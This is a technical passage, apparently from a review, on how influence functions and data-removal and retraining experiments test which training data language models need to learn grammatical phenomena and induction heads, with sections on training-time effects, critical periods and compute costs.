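For simple models such as logistic regression, influence scores agree closely with the results of retraining. For neural networks they often don't. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the mismatch to three causes. First, retraining starts from random parameters and may end up at a different solution, whereas the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model. Second, damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones. Third, researchers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the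 gradients don't add up to zero. For most of the networks they tested, the errors from approximating the mathematics were at least ten times smaller than the errors from these three causes.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores instead estimate, fairly accurately, how a trained model would change if one example had less weight while a penalty kept the model's parameters and predictions close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for much larger models.

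Testing whether concept B depends on concept A means asking what a new model would learn from scratch, and attribution scores from a trained model can miss this. Once a model predicts the verb in "The boy walks" almost perfectly, that verb contributes little to the sentence's gradient. The sentence may then get a low score for a more complex kind of agreement, even if the model could not have learned that kind without seeing such sentences earlier. Influence also changes during training, so scores from one checkpoint can miss what mattered at another.

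*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training data. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test a group of sentences by retraining, but it can't replace the test.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on constructions whose source in the training data they knew. After removing a construction's sentences and confirming which test items the model could no longer get right, they looked for those sentences among the ten with the highest scores for each item. With the best of the three approximations they compared, up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction for quantifiers after "there", but only about 30% did for reflexives. A plain search for shared words found the reflexive sentences every time. Many of the other high-scoring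 sentences were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for "The boy hurt himself". The approximation that ignored curvature did worst, which suggests that even a rough estimate of the inverse Hessian helps. However, they trained each model with a single seed, and influence scores vary between training runs.

### Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences

Dai and colleagues used attribution to look for indirect evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena. They took the phenomena, and the filters for direct evidence of each, from Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), who showed in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* that models often learn a construction even when examples of it are removed from the training data. That study did not identify which of the remaining sentences the models learned from.

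The formula requires a measure of behaviour that changes smoothly, and accuracy doesn't, because the model gets each minimal pair either right or wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin *m*, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and a loss of −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). Each pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−*m*), which is 0.7% for a margin of 5, 21% for a margin of 1.3 and 88% for a margin of −2, so the scores mostly reflect pairs that the model gets wrong or only just gets right. They also divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient, to keep a few sentences with very large gradients from dominating the results.

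They trained five models on the full corpus, with different initial values but the same order of sentences. In each model, they scored every training sentence for each phenomenon, using 307 to 462 minimal pairs per phenomenon. They then set aside the sentences that matched the phenomenon's filter and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as its indirect evidence. They retrained from scratch without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the original model's initial values and data order, and measured the effect of the removal on a separate set of 18,416 pairs.

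Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group did, for every phenomenon in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives accuracy for seven of the phenomena. The lexical group is the 60,000 sentences outside the filter that share the most vocabulary with the test pairs, as measured by BM25, a standard search-engine measure.

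| Phenomenon | Full data | Random removed | Indirect removed | Lexical removed | Direct removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subject-verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
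| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 82.4 | – |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 58.7 | – |

Removing the lexical group had little more effect than removing random sentences for most phenomena, so shared vocabulary can't explain why the influential sentences matter. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes BM25, a word-overlap method, doing better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Word overlap unsurprisingly does badly for grammar, because the same words can appear in different constructions.

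In the last column, removing 60,000 sentences that contain the construction did less harm than removing 60,000 that don't. This is less surprising than it looks, because the indirect group consists of the most influential sentences from a pool of more than a million, while the direct group is a random sample. Removing the most influential direct sentences would be a fairer test. Removing the direct group also leaves much of the direct evidence in place, since the group contains 87% of the examples of agreement across a relative clause but only 13% of those across a prepositional phrase. Only five phenomena had enough direct sentences for the comparison.

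For two phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed only the top 20,000 sentences, a third of the full list, and this still produced about 60% of the extra drop. The extra drop was 5.4 points instead of 8.6 for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, and 1.9 instead of 3.2 for simple subject-verb agreement.

### What the influential sentences contain

Dai and colleagues tested whether the indirect evidence resembles the construction by splitting each filter into its structural conditions and counting how many of them a sentence meets. For example, the conditions for a reflexive across a relative clause include that the reflexive's verb has a subject and that this subject contains a relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where this measure is informative, the influential sentences met more of the conditions than the matched random ones, by a factor of 1.3 to 62 (median 4.7). This suggests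 that sentences containing only parts of a construction help a model learn the whole construction.

Some of this evidence counts as indirect only because of how the filter is defined. One influential sentence for "this" and "those" is "It is not positioned to compete with those products". It contains the agreement being tested, but it passed the filter because "products" is not among the 450 nouns that BLiMP uses. Patil and colleagues designed the filters for determiners, simple subject-verb agreement and passives this way to test whether models extend a construction to new words, so for these phenomena the experiment doesn't show that models learn from sentences without the construction.

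The other filters may also miss examples, and Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand. Missed examples are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary removal experiment, because direct evidence tends to score highly and so will probably end up in the top 60,000. The matched random group comes from the same pool but would contain only about 2.5% of the missed examples, so they could account for part of the extra drop. Dai and colleagues expect few missed examples, since the filters err on the side of removing too much. Removing known direct evidence also had only a small effect, which suggests that missed examples explain little of the drop for those five phenomena. We can't infer this for the rarer phenomena, where a few hundred missed examples could outnumber those that the filter caught.

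### A map of which phenomena share support

Each retrained model can be tested on all 15 phenomena. The results form a table of 225 cells, with a row for each phenomenon whose indirect evidence is missing and a column for each phenomenon tested. This table is the closest thing in this literature to a map of dependencies in grammar, and making it doesn't require guessing the dependencies in advance.

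Removing a phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered the model's accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points compared with the full-data model, and its accuracy on other phenomena by a median of 0.3 points. The influential sentences are therefore not just good training data in general. When two phenomena were in the same BLiMP category, such as agreement or reflexives, removing the evidence for one lowered accuracy on the other by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when they were in different categories.

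One pair accounts for a good part of the difference: agreement in "this sketch" and agreement in "this lucky guy", where an adjective separates the two words. Removing the training sentences selected for either one lowered accuracy on the other, by 8.3 points in one direction and 8.2 in the other. Without these two of the 28 same-category cells, the average drop would be about 1.7 points. That is still four times the average between categories, but it is small compared with the noise in single cells, since removing matched random sentences changed accuracy on individual phenomena by up to 4.7 points, even when averaged over five models. The averages are therefore more reliable than any single link except the strongest.

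The lists of influential sentences show a similar pattern. On average, two phenomena in the same category share 11.7% of their 60,000 sentences, and two in different categories share 5.8%. Two random lists of this length would share about 2.5%. When Dai and colleagues grouped phenomena by this overlap, determiner agreement, subject-verb agreement and reflexives each formed its own branch, so the grouping recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon.

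The exceptions suggest that the overlap partly reflects the design of the tests. Reflexives across a relative clause and agreement across a relative clause belong to different categories but share 14.1% of their evidence, probably because both tests use relative clauses. The two phenomena that involve quantifiers share only 5.0%. The overlap between the relative-clause tests is not necessarily an error, since the two constructions may be linguistically related, but the map needn't follow the categories of grammar.

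### Why shared evidence is not yet a prerequisite

If removing the evidence for A also lowers the score on B, the model may need A to learn B, or it may learn both from the same sentences, with neither contributing to the other. The two kinds of determiner agreement illustrate the problem. They share 38% of their evidence, so removing one list also removes 22,800 sentences from the other. Removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered its score by 8.5 points for "this sketch" and 8.0 for "this lucky guy", and removing the other phenomenon's evidence lowered it by about as much. The simplest explanation is that the two are a single ability in the model, although BLiMP lists them separately.

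Removing only the sentences that appear on A's list and not on B's doesn't help much. If the model uses A when it handles B, sentences that improve A will also improve B and will appear on both lists. Excluding them from the removal would discard the evidence for the dependence. The number of shared sentences also can't show which concept depends on the other, because it is the same for both lists.

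The cross-removal table does have a direction, because the effect of A's evidence on B can differ from the effect of B's evidence on A. The invented figures below show what we would expect if B uses A but A doesn't use B.

| | Drop in A's score | Drop in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A's evidence removed | 12 | 9 |
| B's evidence removed | 1 | 11 |

If both phenomena just drew equally on a common pool of sentences, the 9 and the 1 would be about equal. An asymmetry this large, repeated across models, would make it more plausible that B depends on A. The strongest pair in the real table has almost no asymmetry.

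Asymmetry isn't conclusive either. B may lose more than A just because the model has learned B less well, so a small change in its preferences makes many right answers wrong. The training data may also contain so much other evidence for A that removing the shared sentences hardly affects it. Comparing average margins as well as accuracy would help with the first problem. For the second, researchers could remove groups of several sizes for each concept, then compare the effects on B when A has lost as much from A's removals as B has from B's.

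A test for a strict prerequisite also has to stop the model from learning A, and these removals seldom did. With a pass mark of 80%, the full-data models had learned eight of the 15 phenomena on average, and models retrained without a phenomenon's indirect evidence still passed on six of those eight. The retrained models had still been trained on every sentence that matched A's filter. To test whether B requires A, researchers could remove A's direct evidence and its most influential indirect evidence, keep B's direct examples, and confirm that the model fails A's test before testing it on B.

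### The clash with removing direct evidence

The results of Patil and colleagues show no such families. Dai and colleagues report that when transformers were trained without direct evidence of one phenomenon, accuracy on other phenomena in the same category fell no more on average than accuracy on phenomena in other categories. The relationships found between phenomena therefore depend on which sentences researchers remove, even with the same 15 phenomena, the same corpus and nearly the same models.

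Dai and colleagues suggest that direct evidence is only a modest part of what the models learn from. Its median share of the top 60,000 was 5.7%, and the highest was 34.1%. Sentences that share structure with several phenomena, without being direct evidence for any of them, may link the phenomena in a family. If so, removing direct evidence would leave the links intact, because those sentences would stay in the corpus.

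This is plausible, but the percentages are low partly because the list is so long. Ten of the phenomena have fewer than 60,000 direct sentences, so indirect ones have to fill much of the list however little influence they have. The corpus has about 12,700 direct examples of words like "ever" after a negation. They could fill at most 21% of the list, and they filled 5.7%. But they made up 68% of the 100 most influential sentences for that phenomenon, and direct examples made up 90% for quantifiers after "there". Individual direct examples often have the most influence, and indirect ones matter because there are so many of them.

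A simpler explanation may account for much of the clash. Filtering direct evidence usually had little effect on the filtered phenomenon itself, as Jumelet also stresses, so there was little effect to carry over to related phenomena. In the cross-removal table, the average effect within a category is about a fifth of the median effect on the phenomenon itself. If removing direct evidence lowered a phenomenon's score by 3 points, the same ratio would imply a drop of 0.6 points for related phenomena, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise. On this reading, the earlier experiments hardly tested whether related phenomena are independent, because the model had still learned A.

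Direct evidence may also matter more in larger corpora. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with reflexives lowered accuracy on simple reflexives from 75.0% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Testing such models on related constructions would show whether families of constructions appear when removing direct evidence lowers accuracy.

### Weakly learned phenomena and redundant evidence

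Dai and colleagues found that the largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned. The rank correlation between a phenomenon's accuracy in the full-data models and its extra drop was −.78. They take this to mean that weak phenomena depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. They also suggest that "ever" after "only" may be more fragile than it looks, because accuracy on it fell by half despite a starting score of 82%.

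Part of the correlation probably arises because accuracy only counts whether each margin is above zero. If a removal lowers every margin by 1, a phenomenon whose margins are all around 0.5 will fall from 100% accuracy to 0%, while one whose margins are around 5 will stay at 100%, even though the removed sentences contributed equally to both. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself mean that a phenomenon depends more on the removed sentences.

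Some scores fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, to 6.3% for "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 3.7% for questions with "ever". Lost knowledge alone can't explain these scores, because the models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The question test compares "Should I ever join?" with "I should ever join", and even models trained on the full data chose correctly only 31% of the time. Wikipedia contains far more statements than questions, so a model could prefer the second sentence just because its word order is more familiar. Removing sentences that counteract this preference strengthens it, but that isn't the same as removing the knowledge that "ever" needs a question. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for weakly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences about the templates.

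Redundancy causes the opposite error, where the scores are too low for evidence that matters. For example, a model might have one parameter, set to the average of the values that 100 training sentences call for. If 99 sentences call for 1 and the last calls for 0, the parameter is 0.99. Removing one of the 99 lowers it by about 0.0001, so their individual effects add up to about 0.01. But removing all 99 lowers the parameter to 0, a drop about 100 times as large as that sum. The single sentence that calls for 0 has about 100 times as much influence as any of the others.

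*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also finds that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. This is especially a problem when searching for prerequisites, because the most basic concepts are likely to have the most redundant evidence. The smallest extra drop in the study, 3.2 points, was for simple subject-verb agreement, for which the filter alone matches nearly 12% of the corpus. This could mean that the models don't depend much on the influential sentences, or that hundreds of thousands of other sentences teach the same thing. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only by removing the whole group, which again requires defining a category and filtering it.

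### Attribution for a component inside the model

The behaviour *f* can be something other than a test score. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. They used a measure of how well a head did this as *f* and limited the calculation to the head's own parameters. They then scored the samples that Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters were trained on while the heads were forming.

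To check the scores, they retrained the models over that period and blocked the updates from high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total. The induction heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating high-influence samples made the heads form sooner, while blocking or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, lists from databases and strings of meaningless characters.

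This led to a second test that did not depend on the particular samples. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the influential text and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the smallest model's induction score at the end of the period from 0.432 to 0.485. Attribution had identified a category, repetitive structured text, that researchers could then test.

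The results from Chen and colleagues support the claim that the influential samples help the heads form sooner, but not the claim that the samples are necessary. Models trained with and without those samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and scores still rose when the researchers blocked 95% of all samples during the period. Many other kinds of text can also lead the heads to form, but more slowly.

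Researchers have long suspected that in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows, relies on induction heads. Chen and colleagues also tracked this ability, measuring it by how much lower the loss is around the 500th token of a passage than in the first 50. It got worse when they made induction heads form later and improved when they made them form earlier. They present this as causal evidence for the link but concede that there may be hidden confounders.

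An obvious alternative explanation is that induction heads and in-context learning both develop from the same data. Training on repetitive text strengthens any use of earlier context, so removing that text could weaken in-context learning directly, through parts of the model other than induction heads. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which switching off induction heads in a finished model impaired in-context learning, but this only shows that the finished model uses them. A better test would prevent the heads from forming while leaving the data unchanged, and compare the result with blocking the same number of unrelated heads.

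Chen and colleagues' method can also miss a dependence between components. Induction heads use the output of heads that attend to the previous token, so a sample might help an induction head form only by strengthening one of those earlier heads. The scores miss this indirect effect because they cover only the induction head's own parameters. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but found that this would mix the direct and indirect effects. They had already identified the samples that matter most for previous-token heads, so researchers could block those that have little direct influence on induction heads and see whether the induction heads still form late.

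## When in training the data matters

Removing data for the whole of training can show that a model needs it, but not when the model needs it. To test whether concept A has to come first, researchers have to change when the model sees A's data. They can leave the data out for a limited period (windowed removal), or withhold it from the start and introduce it late.

### Delay and prevention

In both designs the model eventually gets A's data, so the experiment can show whether a gap in that data only delays learning B or prevents it. Suppose a model normally learns B at step 40,000, and researchers remove A's data between steps 10,000 and 20,000. The table gives some hypothetical results.

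| B emerges at step | What the gap did |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | Nothing, so the model didn't need A's data in that period |
| 45,000 | Slowed progress towards B, though other data partly filled in |
| 50,000 | Stopped progress towards B until the data returned |
| 65,000 | Did damage that took another 15,000 steps to repair |
| Not by 100,000 | Prevented the model from learning B within the budget |

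A run that omits the same amount of randomly chosen text from the same period shows how much of the delay would occur whatever text was missing.

If B strictly requires A, and the model learns A once the data returns, B should appear late. In the last row, the model never recovers, so it has lost the ability to learn A or to build on it. That loss is a fact about how the model learns, separate from whether B requires A.

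### Influence at each stage of training

An influence function usually gives each training example one score, calculated from the fully trained model. Lee and colleagues instead measure influence at many checkpoints, which they call stagewise attribution. The usual formula assumes that the loss has reached its minimum, so they use a Bayesian influence function, which needs neither that assumption nor the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives).

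Imagine a cloud of parameter settings around a checkpoint, in which settings with a lower total loss are more likely. The losses on two examples, *i* and *j*, vary across the cloud. Giving example *i* more weight in training makes settings with a high loss on *i* less likely. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on *j*, the average loss on *j* falls as well. The rate at which it changes is the covariance of the two losses, with the sign reversed:

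influence of *i* on *j* = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

A negative value means that example *i* helps the model with example *j*. To estimate this value, Lee and colleagues start from a checkpoint and take a few hundred small training steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the parameters close to the checkpoint. They record the loss on each example at every step and calculate how closely the two losses move together.

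The cloud can contain settings at which the model makes a new distinction and settings at which it doesn't. If the first group makes up a fraction π of the cloud, the difference between the groups adds π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ to the covariance, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss on the two examples. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.09 when π is 10% and peaks at 0.25 when π is 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence can peak while a model is learning something new, and that it can change sign.

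Covariance is symmetric, however, so the influence of *i* on *j* is the same as the influence of *j* on *i*. A peak can show that two examples are relevant to the same change in the model, but not that learning from one depends on having learned from the other.

### How an example can help and later do harm

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it with the sparrow and hurt it on the pine. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hurt it on the sparrow.

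In such a network, one can work out why. A small training step on the dog changes the loss on the sparrow by approximately

−η (*h*_dog · *h*_sparrow) (*e*_dog · *e*_sparrow)

where η is the learning rate, *h* is an item's activity in the middle layer and *e* lists the errors in its predicted properties. Each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Once the network represents both items as animals, the product of the activities is positive, so the step helps the sparrow if the two items' errors mostly point the same way.

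Suppose the dog and the sparrow share four properties, such as being able to move, but the dog has fur and the sparrow has wings. At first the network predicts almost 0 for everything. Both animals have an error of about 1 on each shared property, so multiplying their errors property by property and adding the results gives about 4, and training on the dog helps with the sparrow. Later the network has learned the shared properties but predicts 0.5 for both fur and wings on both animals. The fur prediction should now rise for the dog and fall for the sparrow, and the wings prediction should do the opposite, so the sum is −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5. Training on the dog now hurts the sparrow, because the network still represents the two almost identically and a step that raises the fur prediction for the dog also raises it for the sparrow. Training on the dog hurts the pine in the same way at an earlier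 stage, when the network treats both simply as living things and hasn't yet learned that only the dog moves.

To check that the timing has a real effect, Lee and colleagues retrained the network many times, each time withholding the dog for 100 passes through the data. They spaced the starting points 200 passes apart and compared the loss on other items with that of an uninterrupted run. Withholding the dog hurt learning about the cat most at around pass 3,000 and helped it most at around pass 6,000, the same two points where the influence curve had its extremes. For the sparrow, which shares less with the dog, the most sensitive period came earlier.

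This is good evidence that the method finds the periods when an example matters most. But the researchers added up the loss difference only over the 100 passes of each window, so the comparison doesn't measure lasting harm. Lasting harm is also unlikely in this network, which has 50 middle units for eight items, enough to represent every distinction. More importantly, the stages of an idealised linear network don't depend on one another, so influence can rise, fall and change sign in stages even when no stage requires the one before it.

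### Repeated text in language models

Most of Lee and colleagues' results on language models are observational. They sorted the tokens in a sample of text into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, and measured the influence between classes at published checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to hinder each other. Perhaps the model first learns what brackets have in common and then has to tell them apart, as with the dog and the sparrow. Among tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, influence grew from about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Because Lee and colleagues didn't change the training data for these measurements, the results can suggest when to intervene but can't show what an intervention would do.

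Lee and colleagues also ran one intervention, on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to what came next the first time. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on repeated tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run.

The effect depended strongly on timing. Extra weight in windows that began at step 0 or 1,000 delayed the heads or kept them from forming properly within the 15,000 steps of training. Extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference, and in later windows it made the heads form sooner. In the last two windows, which began at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction score rose steeply during the window, whereas in the ordinary run it peaked around step 9,000.

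If this result holds up, extra practice on a concept can slow the model's learning of that concept when the practice comes too early. A curriculum that puts all of A's data at the start might then leave the model worse at A when it reaches B's data. But all the runs shared one set of starting values, so it's unclear how much the results vary by chance. The experiment also lacked a control that gave extra weight to other tokens. Quadrupling part of the loss makes the updates larger, which might disrupt early training no matter which tokens get the extra weight.

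### Deleting the text that helps induction heads form

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues changed which samples a model learned from while its induction heads were forming. They scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats. The formation window runs from the point where this score rises above about 0.1 to the point where it reaches 0.4 or 0.5. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the window was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contained 1,024,000 samples. The researchers ranked all of these samples by influence and blocked or duplicated the top 100,000.

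Blocking influential samples made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Blocking or duplicating random samples did not have the same effects. A stricter control for duplication used samples that matched the influential ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and unpredictability. Duplicating the influential samples still sped up the heads' formation more, so short repetitions don't fully explain their effect.

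The heads' final scores were similar either way, which suggests facilitation. But the deletion was temporary, so the result doesn't show whether the heads need repetitive text. Influential samples occur at an even rate throughout the period that Chen and colleagues studied, so the model presumably trained on many more after the window closed. Even the run that blocked 95% of all samples kept a random 5%, which would have included repetitive ones. To find out whether the heads can form without such text, researchers would have to remove it for the whole run.

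The even rate doesn't explain why the heads form so suddenly. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Samples from every period worked better than random replacements, so the sudden rise doesn't depend on special text arriving at that moment. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model accumulates evidence steadily until the heads form, and that influential samples make this happen sooner.

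Early practice did harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which accumulation alone wouldn't explain. This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result because the experiments varied different things. Chen and colleagues varied where the samples came from but always used them close to the time when the heads form. For the smallest model, they inserted the duplicates at step 900, and the score rose most steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000. They didn't test whether the same samples would help at step 0.

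Delaying the development of one attention head doesn't always delay the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head lost 0.26 of its induction score after an intervention while others gained, as if they had taken over its function. In the smallest model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. An experiment on a larger model should therefore measure all the heads or test the ability directly.

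### Whether in-context learning depends on the heads

In these experiments, in-context learning weakened or improved along with the induction heads. It may depend on the heads, or repetitive text may train both directly. To separate these explanations, researchers could block repetitive text only after the heads have formed and their scores have levelled off. If in-context learning still suffered while the heads stayed the same, the text must also affect it in a way that doesn't involve the heads. If it didn't suffer, it would be more likely to depend on the heads, although any direct effect of the text might have finished developing by then.

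The score can also improve when the model uses context no better than before. It is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50, and a lower score counts as better in-context learning. If the early loss is 5.0 and the late loss is 4.6, the score is −0.4. If the model gets worse at the opening tokens and the early loss rises to 5.1, the score becomes −0.5. Chen and colleagues found no general loss of language ability after adding influential text, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. Plotting the early and late losses separately would show whether this happened in the deletion runs.

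In the older experiment, from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues left the training data unchanged and penalised BERT for attending to grammatical neighbours, varying how long the penalty lasted. Keeping it on throughout lowered the average BLiMP score after 100,000 steps from .74 to .67. Lifting it after 3,000 steps did no harm, giving a score of .75. But if the penalty stayed on well past step 6,000, by which time the model had begun to rely on another strategy, the usual jump in grammatical attention no longer occurred. The models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the change to that strategy. At least within that training budget, the longer penalty prevented the jump, whereas deleting data only delayed the induction heads. The difference may be due to how long each intervention lasted, or to the penalty actively pushing the model towards an alternative.

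### Withholding a language and restoring it

A critical period is a stage of life when learning a language is relatively easy. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) lists several of its effects. Children who first meet a second language late usually learn it less well than those who meet it early. People who lose contact with their first language in childhood can forget it almost completely, while adults rarely do. People who get no first language during the critical period have lasting difficulties. A critical period in training would be the clearest way for data order to matter, because data that arrived too late could no longer have its usual effect.

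Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models have a critical period for learning language. They trained models on pairs of languages, such as German and English, and kept the amount of data in each language the same. In one condition, the two languages alternated from the start. In another, the model made all its passes through the first language, then trained only on the second. In a third, it trained on the first language, then on both.

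Models trained on the second language late learned it as well as models trained on both languages from the start, or better. They also forgot the first language once training on it stopped, however long that training had lasted. Both results are the opposite of what happens in human adults. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of learning from data, though they consider their results only weak evidence that biology causes it in humans.

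Part of the late learners' advantage could come from recency, because a model that ends its training with English alone has no German examples also changing its parameters. The condition in which the first language continues is fairer in this respect, but it gives the model more of that language in total. Neither problem affects the main conclusion, which only requires that the late learners caught up.

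Constantinescu and colleagues also produced a critical period on purpose. After the model had learned the first language, they used elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to parameters, most strongly for those most important to earlier learning. The model then learned the second language less well and retained more of the first, as adults do. How well a model learns from late data therefore depends on how easily the model can change when the data arrives. A learning rate that falls during training also makes a model harder to change, so an experiment that restores A's data near the end could produce a critical period by accident.

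Speech models give a similar result. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption, in which a child loses one language and acquires another. They trained speech-recognition models on French, German or English for 8,400 updates, then switched to a different language. A model that switched from German to French reached 80% accuracy on French with 30% fewer French updates than a model trained only on French. When the total number of updates was equal, the two models finished at 93.6% and 93.7%, so starting French late made almost no difference to final accuracy.

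Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the model's accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about what it scored when its decoder received scrambled input instead of the sound. But the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers still resembled those of a German model, and models that had lost a language relearned it 14% faster than models learning it for the first time. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a model that had never trained on the lost language removed a significant part of this advantage.

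Some experiments let a model learn A, then remove A's data before introducing B. The model may then fail the test for A, and so pass the manipulation check, while keeping low-level parts of A that still help it learn B. B would then appear not to need A. Withholding A's data from the start avoids this problem because no parts of A are left over from earlier training. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare how quickly the model relearns A with how quickly a model that never had A learns it.

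Some evidence also suggests that early training data can do lasting harm. Plantinga and colleagues describe earlier work in which image classifiers trained first on blurred images permanently lost accuracy, even though they were later trained on sharp ones. Starting with upside-down images did not cause this loss. Upside-down images keep the fine detail from which a network can learn about edges and textures, which blurring removes. Plantinga and colleagues argue that networks have trouble revising low-level features once higher layers have built on them.

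A small speech model in *Developmental Predictive Coding Model for Early Infancy Mono and Bilingual Vocal Continual Learning* (2024) also had more difficulty learning a second language after its critical period. But the model seems to use a different mode of learning after that period ends, so its design may explain the difficulty, much as the added penalty does in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiment.

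If the explanation for the blurred images is right, timing should matter most for whatever a model learns at the lowest level. In text, that might be which characters and word pieces go together, and is less likely to be subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. A failure to learn B after A's data returns would still be ambiguous, because the model could have built on a substitute for A that it can't undo. Researchers could test for this by training a randomly initialized model on the text that follows the gap, with the same learning rates. If that model learns B and the interrupted one doesn't, the earlier training interfered with learning B.

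## What the experiments cost and how the cost is reduced

Retraining takes most of the computing time in a removal experiment. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models to study 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five on the full corpus and 270 on corpora with some sentences removed. This took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or about 21 hours per model. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia H100.) Interrupted and discarded runs took another 270 GPU-hours. Computing the influence scores for every training sentence took only 190 GPU-hours, on a slower processor.

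Every run made 40 passes through the data, but the main results come from checkpoints after 14 to 17 passes, where the full-data models predicted unseen text best. Once that point was known from the five full-data runs, the other runs could have stopped there, which would have cut their training compute by about 60%.

### How many runs a design needs

To test 15 concepts by removal, researchers need two training runs per concept, one without the concept's data and one without matching random data. Repeating each with five seeds takes 15 × 2 × 5 = 150 runs, plus five on the full data. They can test every retrained model on all 15 concepts, so these runs cover all 210 ordered pairs.

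If every removal takes out the same number of sentences, one random control per seed could serve all 15 concepts. This would reduce the number of runs from 150 to 80, but the control would no longer match each concept's sentences in length and vocabulary.

Mixing experiments need a run for every pair of skills. With 15 skills, training on each skill alone and on each of the 105 pairs takes 120 runs per seed, or 600 with five seeds. These runs can be short because the skills-graph procedure usually continues training an existing model for a fixed number of steps.

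Testing for alternative routes to B takes many more runs, because researchers have to remove concepts together. Removing every pair of the 15 concepts, with controls and five seeds, takes 1,050 runs. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs, even with one seed and no controls.

Researchers can train fewer models by removing the evidence for all 14 other concepts at once. If the model fails the tests for all of them and still learns B, it needs none of them to learn B, alone or in combination. If it doesn't learn B, researchers can restore half of the evidence and try again. The drawback is that, at 60,000 sentences per concept, the removal could take out up to a third of the corpus that Dai and colleagues used, including many sentences that directly help the model learn B.

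### The bill for a larger model

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program calculates how to change the parameters. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations, or about 29,000 GPU-hours if each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The 150 runs would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, or six months on 1,000 GPUs.

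The table applies these figures to each design. The small-model column uses the average of 21 hours per run, and the large-model column uses the rule of thumb.

| Design for 15 concepts | Runs | GPU-hours, 67 million parameters | GPU-hours, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill alone and in every pair, one seed | 120 | 2,500 | 3.5 million |
| Remove each concept, with controls, five seeds | 150 | 3,100 | 4.4 million |
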